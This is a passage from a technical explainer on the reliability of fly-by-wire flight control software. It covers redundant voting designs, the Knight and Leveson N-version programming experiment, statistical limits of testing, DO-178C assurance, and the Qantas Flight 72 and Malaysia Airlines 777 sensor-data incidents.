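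This voter uses one sensor's reading as long as that sensor seems healthy, instead of taking the middle value. If the sensor has a brief fault, the voter can repeat the last good reading for a limited number of cycles. It excludes a sensor permanently only after the fault has lasted a set time.

These guarantees assume that the sensors work in step, that no more than a fixed number develop faults in the same cycle, that the hardware receiving their readings never fails, and that no Byzantine faults occur. The Shuttle's cracked diode would have violated the last assumption. A common cause that disabled most of the sensors at once would break the limit on simultaneous faults, and the proof does not establish how likely that is. Even if a voter's logic is proven correct, the probability of its assumptions failing still has to meet the 10^-9 limit.

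Neither proof applies directly to the 777, because both assume synchronised units and Boeing deliberately left its computers unsynchronised.

### Voting compared with Airbus's pairs

The 777 differs from Airbus practice mainly in what happens between a fault and its detection. A wrong command can move an A320's control surface until the monitor confirms the error, but on the 777 the other two computers outvote the command before it reaches the surface. The 777 also does not depend on a standby actuator taking over.

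Airbus's design has the advantage that even the last surviving pair can check itself, and the flight control computers do not have to agree with each other on every command. Its separately written software also gives some protection against programming errors, and the 777's common source code lacks this protection. Boeing's design has the advantage that there was only one program to specify, check and correct, with a simple analog path available if that program failed. The value of Airbus's separate programs depends on whether different teams make different mistakes.

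Boeing and Airbus also give pilots different authority. If a 777 pilot tries to bank too steeply, the control wheel becomes much harder to turn, but the pilot can overcome the force. An A320 pilot in normal law cannot exceed the bank limit.

Boeing's voting system was expensive, and Yeh later proposed a cheaper one for future aircraft. It kept three flight computers and four ACEs but reduced each computer to two lanes with different processors, which check each other much as Airbus's pairs do. If one type of processor had a design flaw, the lanes would disagree and the computer would shut down, whereas the third lane in a 777 computer allows the computer to keep running. In a later version, Yeh restored mid-value selection but moved it into the four ACEs. Each ACE would control only a quarter of the primary surfaces instead of half, so a voter failure could do less damage and the voters would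 not have to meet such a strict limit.

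## An experiment on independently written software, and what testing can prove

The A320 carries four separately written flight control programs, while every lane of the 777's flight computers runs the same one. Airbus's extra programs are worth their cost only if different programmers make different mistakes. In the early 1980s many engineers assumed that they did. Researchers proposed a method called N-version programming, in which several teams write a program from the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. If the versions failed independently, the voting arithmetic for hardware channels would apply to software too.

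Some advocates expected voting to make up for testing each version less. John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson of the University of California, Irvine, doubted the assumption that the versions would fail independently and designed an experiment to test it.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) gave one specification to 27 students, nine in Virginia and 18 in California. The task came from an aerospace company's simplified anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points of simulated radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson had corrected ambiguities in the specification that an earlier experiment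 exposed.

The students each wrote their program alone, in Pascal, and were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set might have filtered out the faults the programs shared.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. They compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a 28th program that had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference as a failure. They estimated that real use would take about 20 years to produce a million such unusual radar events.

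The 27 programs were generally reliable. Six never failed, and 23, including those six, gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. On average, a program failed on 0.07% of inputs. The worst program failed 9,656 times.

To find out how many failures should coincide by chance, let p₁ to p₂₇ be the programs' individual failure rates. If failures are independent, the probability that no program fails on a given input is

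P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇).

A similar sum gives P₁, the probability that exactly one fails. The probability that two or more fail is then 1 − P₀ − P₁. With the measured rates, this predicts about 127 such inputs in a million, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates. The experiment produced 1,255:

| Programs failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
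|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the failures had been independent, the total would have varied around 127 with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed total was 100.51 standard deviations above 127. Knight and Leveson needed a difference of 2.33 standard deviations to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

### Why separate programmers fail together

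Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which occurred in two or more programs. The shared faults that they analysed all occurred in programs from both universities, so bad habits picked up at one university would not explain them.

Some of the faults unique to one program were simple slips. One student typed y[i] instead of y[j], and the program failed 1,297 times. The shared faults were usually subtler. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of the comparisons in this task.

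Two programs can also fail on the same input because of different faults. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) analysed the faults further and developed a formal model of how this happens. They concluded that minor changes in how the programmers worked would do little to prevent such failures.

Two NASA researchers, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee, had already published a theoretical reason in 1985. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on a particular input. Two programmers who never communicate will both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a double failure is

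mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term on the right is what the independence assumption predicts. The second is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, that each of two programs has a 5% chance of failing on any one of them, and that neither fails on the rest. A single program then fails on 0.05% of inputs. If failures were independent across all inputs, both programs would fail on 2.5 inputs in ten million. Both actually fail on 0.01 × 0.05², or 2.5 in 100,000, which is 100 times as many, even when the programmers work separately.

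Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to teams that use deliberately different methods. If the inputs that are hard with one method are easy with the other, the extra term can be negative, meaning the programs fail together less often than independence predicts. This is the best theoretical argument for Airbus's practice of giving its two types of computer different specifications as well as different programmers. Nobody has measured the size of this effect for flight control software.

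### The critics and the reply

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom exercise, with a six-page specification, no requirement for a rigorous development method, and only 200 acceptance tests, far too few for critical software. Avizienis conjectured that with better practice the programmers would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also said their own experiments had given different results.

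Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), answered that their programs were more reliable than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The 200 tests were only an entry requirement, and the students had already done their own testing. Knight and Leveson had also kept the programmers apart as strictly as UCLA had, and some were 3,000 miles from each other. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience had written a program whose failures coincided with those of a program by a student with no such experience.

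A later experiment at UCLA, with six programs for an aircraft control problem, used a 64-page specification. Knight and Leveson argued that much of it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left the programmers less room to differ. The UCLA researchers counted identical faults but did not test statistically whether failures coincided.

Their fault counts fit a suggestion by Knight and Leveson that shared mistakes are harder to remove. The 82 faults found before acceptance included one identical pair. Later tests found only five more faults, including another identical pair. These numbers are tiny, but if testers tend to overlook the same cases as programmers, testing will remove the unusual faults first and leave the shared ones.

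The most persuasive answer came from a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities, which Eckhardt and colleagues reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability* (1991). Its development method was close to UCLA's, and one of the critics, John Kelly, took part. According to Knight and Leveson, its results also contradicted the assumption that independently written programs fail independently.

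One objection to Knight and Leveson's experiment is that they counted a coincidence whenever two programs were wrong on the same input, even if their wrong answers differed. This matters more for the A320 than for a voting system, because when both sides of a command/monitor pair are wrong, the computer still shuts itself off unless their errors nearly match. But if the input is hard for every program, the next computer may shut off as well, as both SECs did at Tallinn.

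Knight and Leveson concluded that the versions did not fail independently on this problem, but that the result might not extend to others. They said that calculations assuming independence would overstate the reliability of N-version programming, but they did not say the method was useless.

### How much voting still helps

Several experiments let us compare the average single program with the average group of three that decides by majority vote. The first three rows come from Knight and Leveson's reply. The last comes from *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), which repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems as the programmers.

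| Experiment | Programs | One program fails | Three with a vote fail | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 94% |
| Kelly, UCLA | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 26% |
| NASA | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 97% |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 0.00039 | 0.00013 | 66% |

Kelly used only 100 test cases and may have chosen difficult ones, so his row is hard to compare with the others. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting removed about 19 out of 20 failures. But groups of three programs still failed on about 40 inputs in a million, compared with about one in a million if the programs had failed independently.

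The 2026 experiment used the original specification and five AI coding tools running 23 models. Each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 acceptance tests. On 429 of a million inputs, two or more of those 48 programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

Most of the faulty programs contained the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. That circle is larger than necessary when the points form a long, flat triangle, because a smaller circle whose diameter is the longest side also contains the third point. The mistake appeared in programs written with different tools and in different languages. More than half of the pairs of faulty programs in different languages failed on exactly the same inputs.

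Ron and colleagues consider their results strong evidence for N-version programming, because 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups of three never failed. However, 27 of the 48 programs were flawless, and in any group with at least two flawless members, the majority is always correct. Of the successful groups, 10,296 were of this kind. In the other 7,000 groups, at least two members had faults, and voting removed every failure in 1,548 of them, or 22%. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, slightly more than the average single program.

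Voting was very effective against unusual mistakes. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed only 419 times. But voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three members shared.

A second program is therefore worth having on an aircraft, but designers cannot calculate the chance of both programs failing together by multiplying their failure rates. The money might also do more good elsewhere, such as in testing a single program more thoroughly. Knight and Leveson knew of only one experiment that had compared these two approaches.

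### Why tests cannot reach one in a billion

If separate programs can't provide the number, the obvious alternative is to measure the reliability of the complete system. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If it has in fact run that long without a failure, the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one for which

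e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/T ≈ 3/T.

Showing that λ is no more than 10^-9 per hour requires a T of about 3 billion hours. One system would have to run for 340,000 years, or 10,000 copies for 34 years, without a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center examined three ways around this and rejected all of them.

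Running the tests faster than real time helps with a program that receives one input a day. A flight control computer receives ten or more every second and already uses much of its capacity to keep up, so its tests can't be sped up much.

Another approach is to extrapolate from debugging. Failures become rarer as programmers remove faults, and a statistical model can project the trend. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of debugging. A flight control program running ten times a second would need a probability of about 3 × 10^-15. If the trend continued perfectly, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach that level, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

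The third way is to build the system from several programs that are each reliable enough to measure. This requires evidence that the programs fail independently, which ordinary tests cannot provide. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures are independent, any two will fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually do so once in ten million, a test lasting 100 years has only about an 8% chance of showing it. Engineers who saw no coinciding failures and assumed independence would calculate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

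Experiments such as Knight and Leveson's can therefore refute independence for programs that fail fairly often, but no feasible experiment can confirm it for programs that almost never fail. Butler and Finelli saw two options, to relax the requirement or to give up on showing by experiment that software meets it, and found neither appealing.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a good record predicts. If engineers start with no opinion about the failure rate, and the software then runs for t hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

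t/(t + t) = 1/2.

Software that has run for a thousand hours without failure thus has even odds of running for another thousand without failure. To predict with confidence that it will run for a billion hours, engineers need either far more than a billion hours of experience with it or good reasons, before testing begins, to expect it to work. Littlewood and Strigini noted that, for the most critical uses, developers usually didn't rigorously demonstrate that their software met the requirement.

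### What the fleet record supports

Airliners in service accumulate far more hours than any laboratory test. The A320 family had flown 176 million flights and 328 million hours by around the end of 2025, according to Surf Wiki. Airbus' *A320 Family* (2026) gives more than 44 million hours for the newer A320neo versions alone. Airbus' *Accident Rates by Category & Generation* counts 293 million flights by all fly-by-wire jets, including those of other manufacturers. The table shows the upper bound on the failure rate if none of these hours had included a catastrophic flight control failure:

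| Experience | Hours | 95% upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 test flights of two hours | 2,000 | 1.5 × 10^-3 |
| A320neo family | 44 million | 7 × 10^-8 |
| Whole A320 family | 328 million | 9 × 10^-9 |
| All fly-by-wire jets, at two hours per flight | 586 million | 5 × 10^-9 |
| Required for 10^-9 | 3 billion | 1 × 10^-9 |

Even with a perfect record over nearly four decades, the A320 family would have only about a ninth of the flight hours needed. The row for all fly-by-wire jets comes closer, but it combines designs with different computers and software, so it provides little evidence about any one of them.

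At Tallinn in 2018, all four of the computers that could move an A320's elevators stopped doing so. One event in T hours raises the 95% bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, or 1.4 × 10^-8 per hour for the A320 family. Airbus had classed that failure condition as hazardous, for which the limit is 10^-7 per hour. If Tallinn is the only such event, the fleet's experience is enough to show that the A320 meets the hazardous limit, but not that it meets the catastrophic one.

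Fly-by-wire jets have a very good accident record. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives them a ten-year average of 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, against 0.14 for the previous generation. The rates for aircraft destroyed or damaged beyond repair are 0.10 and 0.44. If a flight averages two hours, 0.04 per million flights is 2 × 10^-8 per hour. This rate for accidents from every cause is a fifth of the 10^-7 per hour that British regulators once allowed for system failures alone.

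Fly-by-wire jets had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the ten years to 2025, and over the longer record their rate of such accidents was 91% lower than the previous generation's. Airbus credits much of the improvement to envelope protection. The comparison supports that explanation, but it can't separate the effect of envelope protection from the effects of other differences between the generations, such as the aircraft's age, their other equipment and the airlines that fly them.

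These figures are less informative about the flight control computers. Airbus's loss-of-control category leaves out accidents caused mainly by a system failure, the kind at issue here. The statistics exclude training flights, so the Tallinn accident does not appear. They also omit the Boeing 787 crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established its cause.

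Software updates weaken the evidence further. The 3/T formula applies only if the same system runs throughout. A new version may remove one fault and introduce another, so on a strict reading the count of hours restarts with each update. According to Surf Wiki, 11,481 A320-family aircraft are in service. If each flew eight hours a day with identical software, the fleet would need about 89 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. After two years with a new version, the bound would be 4.5 × 10^-8 per hour.

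Discarding the earlier version's record is too harsh if the change was small. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes statistical methods that give some credit for that record if there are grounds, other than the new version's flying hours, to believe that the change made the software no worse. The 2025 recall of A320s concerned a weakness in one version of the ELAC, so that belief can be wrong in practice.

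### Assurance levels instead of a probability

Regulators do not ask for a software failure rate at all. The usual way to comply in the United States and Europe is to follow DO-178C, a standard that the American aviation body RTCA published in 2011 with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. It sets objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing the software. Their number depends on the worst effect that an error in the software could have on the aircraft:

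| Worst effect | Level | Objectives | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 71 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| Hazardous | B | 69 | Every outcome of every decision |
| Major | C | 62 | Every statement |
| Minor | D | 26 | No requirement |
| None | E | 0 | No requirement |

Developers refine the system's requirements into detailed software requirements, and then into code. They must be able to trace each step in both directions. Every requirement needs code that implements it and tests that check it. Every piece of code must also trace back to a requirement, because code without one might do something nobody intended.

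The coverage rule for level A is the best-known part of the standard. Suppose a program changes to its ground mode if the aircraft is slow and either the left or the right wheels carry weight. Three conditions that are each true or false can combine in eight ways. The developers do not have to test all eight, but they must show that each condition can change the decision by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough:

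| Slow | Left wheels loaded | Right wheels loaded | Ground mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in speed, the first and third only in the left wheels, and the last two only in the right wheels. These tests catch a condition that the programmer left out or combined wrongly, but not a mistake in the requirement itself, such as ignoring a bounce that lasts one second.

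None of these levels corresponds to a failure rate. DO-178C gives no guidance on models that predict software reliability. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes its reason, which is that the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". The standard allows developers to use separately written programs as additional protection, but treats the degree of protection as usually impossible to measure.

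The software process is only loosely connected to the numerical limits on failure. From level B to level A, the limit for random failures becomes 100 times stricter, while software developers have two more objectives to meet and a person other than the author must check 30 of the objectives instead of 18.

### Whether assurance supports the number

One defence of this arrangement is based on the FAA's distinction between random failures, which are subject to the 10^-9 limit, and design errors, which a disciplined process has to prevent.

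Butler and Finelli accept that software does not fail the way hardware does, but they reject the conclusion that probability is irrelevant to it. A software fault is present from the start, and the inputs that trigger it arrive at random. The SECs at Tallinn had contained the same error on every earlier flight, and only a rare combination of events exposed it. Such a combination has a rate per flight hour, whether or not anyone can calculate it. A fault tree that leaves out software errors in effect gives them a probability of zero.

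Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concluded that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is "relatively modest".

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) offers a more favourable interpretation, in which assurance provides confidence that the software has no serious faults and experience then adds to that confidence. When regulators approve a new aircraft type, they need enough confidence for, say, the first six months, when only a few aircraft are flying, rather than for the type's entire life. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports a prediction for the next six with a larger fleet, and so on.

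Initial confidence in the software makes a large difference to what failure-free flights can prove. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the software is free of dangerous faults, and it then completes a certain number of flights without failing. The probability that it will complete the same number again is at least 97%, whatever the failure rate of any remaining fault. Without the initial confidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 50%. If the fleet grows so fast that the next period contains ten times as many flights as all the earlier ones, the 97% minimum drops to about 93%.

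This argument describes fairly well how a new airliner enters service, and it explains why regulators can reasonably approve an aircraft after perhaps a thousand test flights. But the 90% is a judgement about what DO-178C achieves, and nobody has derived it from data. Even 97% leaves a 3% chance that a dangerous fault will appear in the next period. The argument supports a decision to keep flying and watch closely, but it does not establish a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour.

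Mathematical proof could provide a firmer basis for the initial confidence, and a supplement to DO-178C allows developers to replace some tests with it. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argued that proof is practical only if engineers design the system for analysis from the start. Even then, a proof shows only that the program meets its specification.

The fleet record is the best evidence that software assurance works. In hundreds of millions of flight hours, flight control software has been a main cause of very few accidents, a better result than critics could have predicted from theory alone. For the most widely used designs, the evidence supports a rate of around 10^-8 such accidents per hour, and the further step to 10^-9 rests on engineering judgement.

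### Functions that a machine has learned

Both the process and the judgement assume that engineers can explain why each piece of code is there. They cannot do this for a neural network. Developers who want a program to recognise a runway in a camera image, for example, cannot write a requirement that defines a runway in terms of pixels. Instead they collect labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numerical weights until the network's answers match the labels, so no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

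The coverage rules also lose most of their value for neural networks. The code that runs a network is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, so one image may be enough to execute every statement. But the weights determine the network's behaviour, and the test shows almost nothing about them.

EASA calls its approach learning assurance, and set out a general framework for it in Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it opened for comment in November 2025. The proposal covers systems that learn from data and either assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. Developers would first define the conditions in which the function will operate, such as the range of weather, light and runway types. They would then show that their data represent those conditions, check the trained model on data not used in training, and check it again after installing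 it on the aircraft's hardware. EASA planned a second proposal to connect this framework to the rules for particular areas of aviation.

SAE International, an American engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have worked since 2019 on a joint standard, numbered ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe, that would give developers a detailed process. The first edition focuses on models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. If a network kept changing in flight, each change would create a new version with no record.

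Learning assurance replaces part of the tracing from requirements to code with statistics, so the limits of testing apply again. If a network classifies n independent test images without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/n. Showing an error rate of at most one in a million therefore takes about 3 million images without an error, and they must be representative of what the aircraft will meet. A camera that takes ten images a second would take a million in just over a day. Successive images are much alike, so errors would come in clusters, but the images would also be less useful as independent tests.

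Designers can avoid relying on the network by adding a simpler monitor and a conventional backup. The monitor checks the network's proposed action against fixed limits, and the backup takes over if the action is unsafe. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes such an arrangement for vehicles, with a "doer", a "checker" and a "fallback". In aviation, the standards body ASTM has published a practice for it, F3269, under the name run-time assurance. The monitor and backup can be small enough for developers to trace, test and perhaps prove correct by established methods.

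This resembles the A320's command/monitor pair, except that the two sides are deliberately unequal. The difference has a mathematical advantage. Littlewood and John Rushby showed in 2012 that if a monitor is simple enough to be possibly perfect, engineers can multiply the first system's failure rate by the probability that the monitor is imperfect, without assuming that two faulty programs fail independently. Suppose a learned function makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor is perfect. The combined rate is at most

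10^-4 × 0.01 = 10^-6 per hour.

Reaching a failure probability of 10^-9 would require 99.999% confidence in the monitor and a backup that works whenever the monitor switches to it.

A monitor is also useful only where designers can describe danger in simple terms. A program can easily check that a command would not bank the aircraft beyond 65 degrees or take it below a safe height, but it can't easily check that a strip of grey in a camera image is the right runway, because a program that could do so reliably would make the network unnecessary. To check the runway, the monitor needs a different source of information, such as satellite navigation, and its protection depends on that source being correct.

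## Qantas Flight 72 and other cases of bad sensor data passing the checks

On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72 dived twice over the Indian Ocean because its flight control computers accepted a false angle of attack from one faulty unit. The Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years and published its findings in *In-flight upset* (2011). Tests found no defect in the flight control computers that could explain the dives.

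### Two dives in three minutes

The A330 has three ADIRUs, each with its own angle-of-attack sensor. At 12:40 local time, while the aircraft was cruising at 37,000 feet in clear weather, the first unit began to mix brief false values, or spikes, into its correct data. It usually reported an angle of attack of about 2 degrees, but for fractions of a second the value jumped to 50.6 degrees.

The autopilot disconnected within two seconds. Over the next two minutes the crew heard at least ten stall warnings and seven overspeed warnings, each of which stopped almost as soon as it began. The speed and altitude on the captain's display fluctuated, so he flew by the first officer's display and the standby instruments.

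The unit marked its attitude and acceleration data as invalid but sent its air data, including the spikes, as valid. The crew could have prevented the dives only by switching off the air data part of the unit, and they received no message to do so.

At 12:42:27 the computers moved the elevators 10 degrees nose-down. The nose dropped to 8.4 degrees below the horizon, and the dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seatbelt against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on the sidestick within about a second, but the aircraft took about two seconds to respond. It lost 690 feet before it began to climb back. Less than three minutes after the first dive, while the crew were working through fault messages, the computers commanded a second, weaker dive, and the aircraft lost 400 feet.

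The dives injured at least 110 passengers and nine crew members, 12 of them seriously. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened. The captain flew by hand to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport, and landed 50 minutes after the first dive.

### The 1.2-second filter

The A330's computers used mid-value selection for most of the data from the three ADIRUs. This works less well for the angle of attack because sensor 1 is on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, both right-hand sensors can be wrong by a similar amount, and the middle value is then one of the wrong ones. Airbus therefore had the computers use the average of sensors 1 and 2.

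To keep a bad reading out of this average, Airbus added a filter with three rules:

1. The computers compared each sensor with the middle value of the three, 25 times a second. If a sensor differed from it by more than a set amount for over a second, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
2. If sensor 1 or 2 differed too much even for a moment, the computers ignored both and held the last good value for 1.2 seconds.
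3. When the 1.2 seconds were over, the computers took the current average of sensors 1 and 2 without comparing it with sensor 3. They then returned to normal operation, in which they also limited how fast the value could change. This limit did not apply to the first new value.

The filter could handle almost any fault in one sensor. If a reading jumped and stayed wrong, the computers rejected it after one second, before the hold ended. If it jumped only briefly, it was correct again by the time they next used it. Further spikes during the hold had no effect.

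The exception was a pair of short spikes, with the second present exactly when the hold ended. The first was too short for the computers to reject the unit, and the end of the hold was the only time they accepted a new value without checking it. Airbus reproduced the first dive in a simulation of this sequence. In the timeline below, the length of the first spike is an assumption, and all angles are in degrees.

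| Seconds from first spike | Before 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | 1.2 to 1.6 | After 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 | 2.3 | **50.6** | 2.3 | **50.6** | 2.3 |
| Sensor 2 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Computers' action | Average | Hold last good value | Keep holding | Accept new average | Limit rate of change |
| Angle used | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | **26** | Falls slowly from 26 |

The false angle was the average of the spike and the correct reading:

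(50.6 + 2.3) / 2 ≈ 26 degrees.

Two functions responded to the false angle of attack. Envelope protection commanded 4 degrees of nose-down elevator to prevent a stall, and another function, which counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed, added 6 degrees. Because of the limit on the rate of change, which was meant to keep out sudden errors, the angle fell so slowly after the spike ended that the two functions stayed active for about 1.8 seconds in all. During that time the captain's sidestick had no effect.

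A larger error would have done less harm, because above 30 degrees the computers would have left normal law, removing the 4 degrees that came from envelope protection.

Each of the A330's computers is a command/monitor pair, and both sides calculated the same dive. Their clocks were not synchronised, so they read the false angle at slightly different moments, and the monitor treated the resulting difference as a fault. Within a few seconds of the first dive, one computer had stopped controlling the elevators and another had shut down. But the computers that took over ran the same program on the same data. After the second dive, so many had recorded faults that the aircraft changed to alternate law, which has no angle-of-attack protection.

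### How the flaw entered the design

Airbus had introduced the 1.2-second hold to correct an earlier voting failure. The first version of the software for the A330 and the four-engined A340 processed the angle of attack as the A320's did. On an A340 test flight in December 1991, both right-hand sensors were wrong for a time, and the computers rejected the left-hand one, which was correct. Airbus redesigned the filter and chose 1.2 seconds as the longest time the aircraft could rely on an old value during a fast manoeuvre.

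The safety assessment considered a false angle of attack that caused a dive the crew could not counteract. Airbus classed this failure as hazardous, which limits its probability to 10^-7 per flight hour, but set itself a target of 10^-9. The only cause its engineers identified was two units supplying wrong data at the same time. They calculated the probability of this as below 10^-9 and concluded that no failure of a single unit could cause such a dive.

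The engineers had some reason to overlook repeated spikes. The ADIRU manufacturer's analysis of possible failures did not include them, and Airbus knew that spikes occurred on many flights but had seen very few on any one flight. The ATSB concluded that engineers could probably have found the flaw by systematically testing all kinds of input in each mode of the filter, especially during changes between modes. It doubted that the automated safety analysis tools of the time would have helped, because they mostly tested the effects of failures that engineers already knew about.

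A model checker like the one Backes and colleagues used on NASA's design might do better with a filter this small, but engineers would first have to specify that no single unit may cause a dive.

By the end of 2009 the A330 and A340 had flown more than 28 million hours, and Qantas Flight 72 was the only flight on which false data from an ADIRU had moved the elevators. The ATSB considered this rate, about 3.6 × 10^-8 per hour, acceptable for a hazardous condition. However, an estimate based on one event is uncertain, and its 95% upper bound of 4.7 events in 28 million hours, or 1.7 × 10^-7 per hour, is above the limit for such a condition. The observed rate was also about 36 times Airbus's own target.

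The ATSB agreed that the condition was hazardous rather than catastrophic, mainly because the same fault would have less effect near the ground. The high-speed function does not operate during an approach, and below 500 feet envelope protection acts only after a two-second delay. In simulations just above that height, the aircraft lost less than 100 feet of altitude.

### What went wrong in the ADIRU

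The faulty unit was an LTN-101, made by Northrop Grumman. Its processor packs each number into a message with a label that identifies the quantity. In the faulty state, it sometimes combined the number for one quantity with the label for another, as if it had sent an altitude labelled as an angle of attack. The unit checked whether its numbers were within a plausible range before packing them. Most of the spikes would have passed even if the check had come afterwards.

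The ATSB found three occurrences in more than 128 million hours of operation by units of this model, all of them on Qantas A330s:

| Date | Unit | Effect on the flight | When the crew switched off its air data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September 2006 | No. 4167 | False warnings | After 30 minutes |
| 7 October 2008 | No. 4167 | False warnings, two dives | Never |
| 27 December 2008 | No. 4122 | False warnings, autopilot disconnected | After 28 seconds |

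After the 2006 flight, mechanics restarted and tested the unit, found nothing wrong and left it in service. Two years later, the same unit caused the dives. Similar faults had lasted half an hour on the 2006 flight without affecting the elevators, which shows how exact the timing had to be. On Flight 72, the flight data recorder stored only one in every 16 values that the unit sent, but it still captured more than 40 spikes in the angle-of-attack data, almost all of them harmless.

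Investigators never established what triggered the fault. They tested unit 4167 under heat, vibration and electromagnetic interference, and examined its software, but could not reproduce the failure. They judged a software error, corrupted software, a broken component and interference all unlikely.

All three failures happened off Western Australia, where a naval station near Learmonth transmits powerful radio signals. The possible link attracted a lot of public attention, but the signals at the aircraft's positions were several orders of magnitude weaker than those the ADIRU was built to withstand.

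The remaining possible cause was an energetic particle striking a chip, as in a single event upset. The processor modules in both affected units lacked the error correction that the manufacturer added to later ones. But more than 8,000 units of this model were in service, and it would be a strange coincidence if particles had caused the same rare failure twice in one unit and hardly ever in the rest. The ATSB therefore suspected that a small number of units had a slight hardware weakness that made them vulnerable to some rare event. It could not identify the component, and testing the units in a particle beam was not practicable. There was not enough evidence to show whether a particle had been involved.

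Airbus could protect the aircraft without knowing what triggered the fault. Eight days after the accident, it told A330 crews to switch off both parts of an ADIRU if a fault message appeared for its inertial part. European and Australian regulators made the procedure mandatory. The crew on 27 December followed it and so stopped the false air data quickly.

Airbus then removed the 1.2-second hold from the software and added a check that rejects any unit producing oscillating readings. Qantas had installed the new version on all its A330s by November 2009. Northrop Grumman made the ADIRU's self-test more sensitive so that the unit would stop transmitting after such a failure.

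### The 777 that used a failed sensor again

The ATSB knew of one earlier case in which an ADIRU failure had upset a civilian aircraft's flight. On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth for Kuala Lumpur when the crew received a low-airspeed warning. According to the ATSB's report, *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, Western Australia* (2007), the display showed at the same moment that the aircraft was slipping sideways as far as the scale allowed. The nose then rose without a command from the pilots. The aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet and slowed from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning went off.

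The A330 has three separate ADIRUs, while the 777 has one with redundant parts inside it, including several accelerometers. One accelerometer had failed in June 2001, and the unit had excluded it and used the others. When a second failed in 2005, a software error let the unit treat readings from the first as valid again. The unit then sent false acceleration readings to the autopilot and the flight computers.

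Any voting scheme that excludes faulty parts depends on those parts staying excluded, a property that Backes and colleagues later proved for NASA's design. On the 777, the record of the first failure was correct, but the software did not use it when it had to replace the second sensor. The aircraft had flown for four years before the error appeared, because the error had no effect until the second sensor failed.

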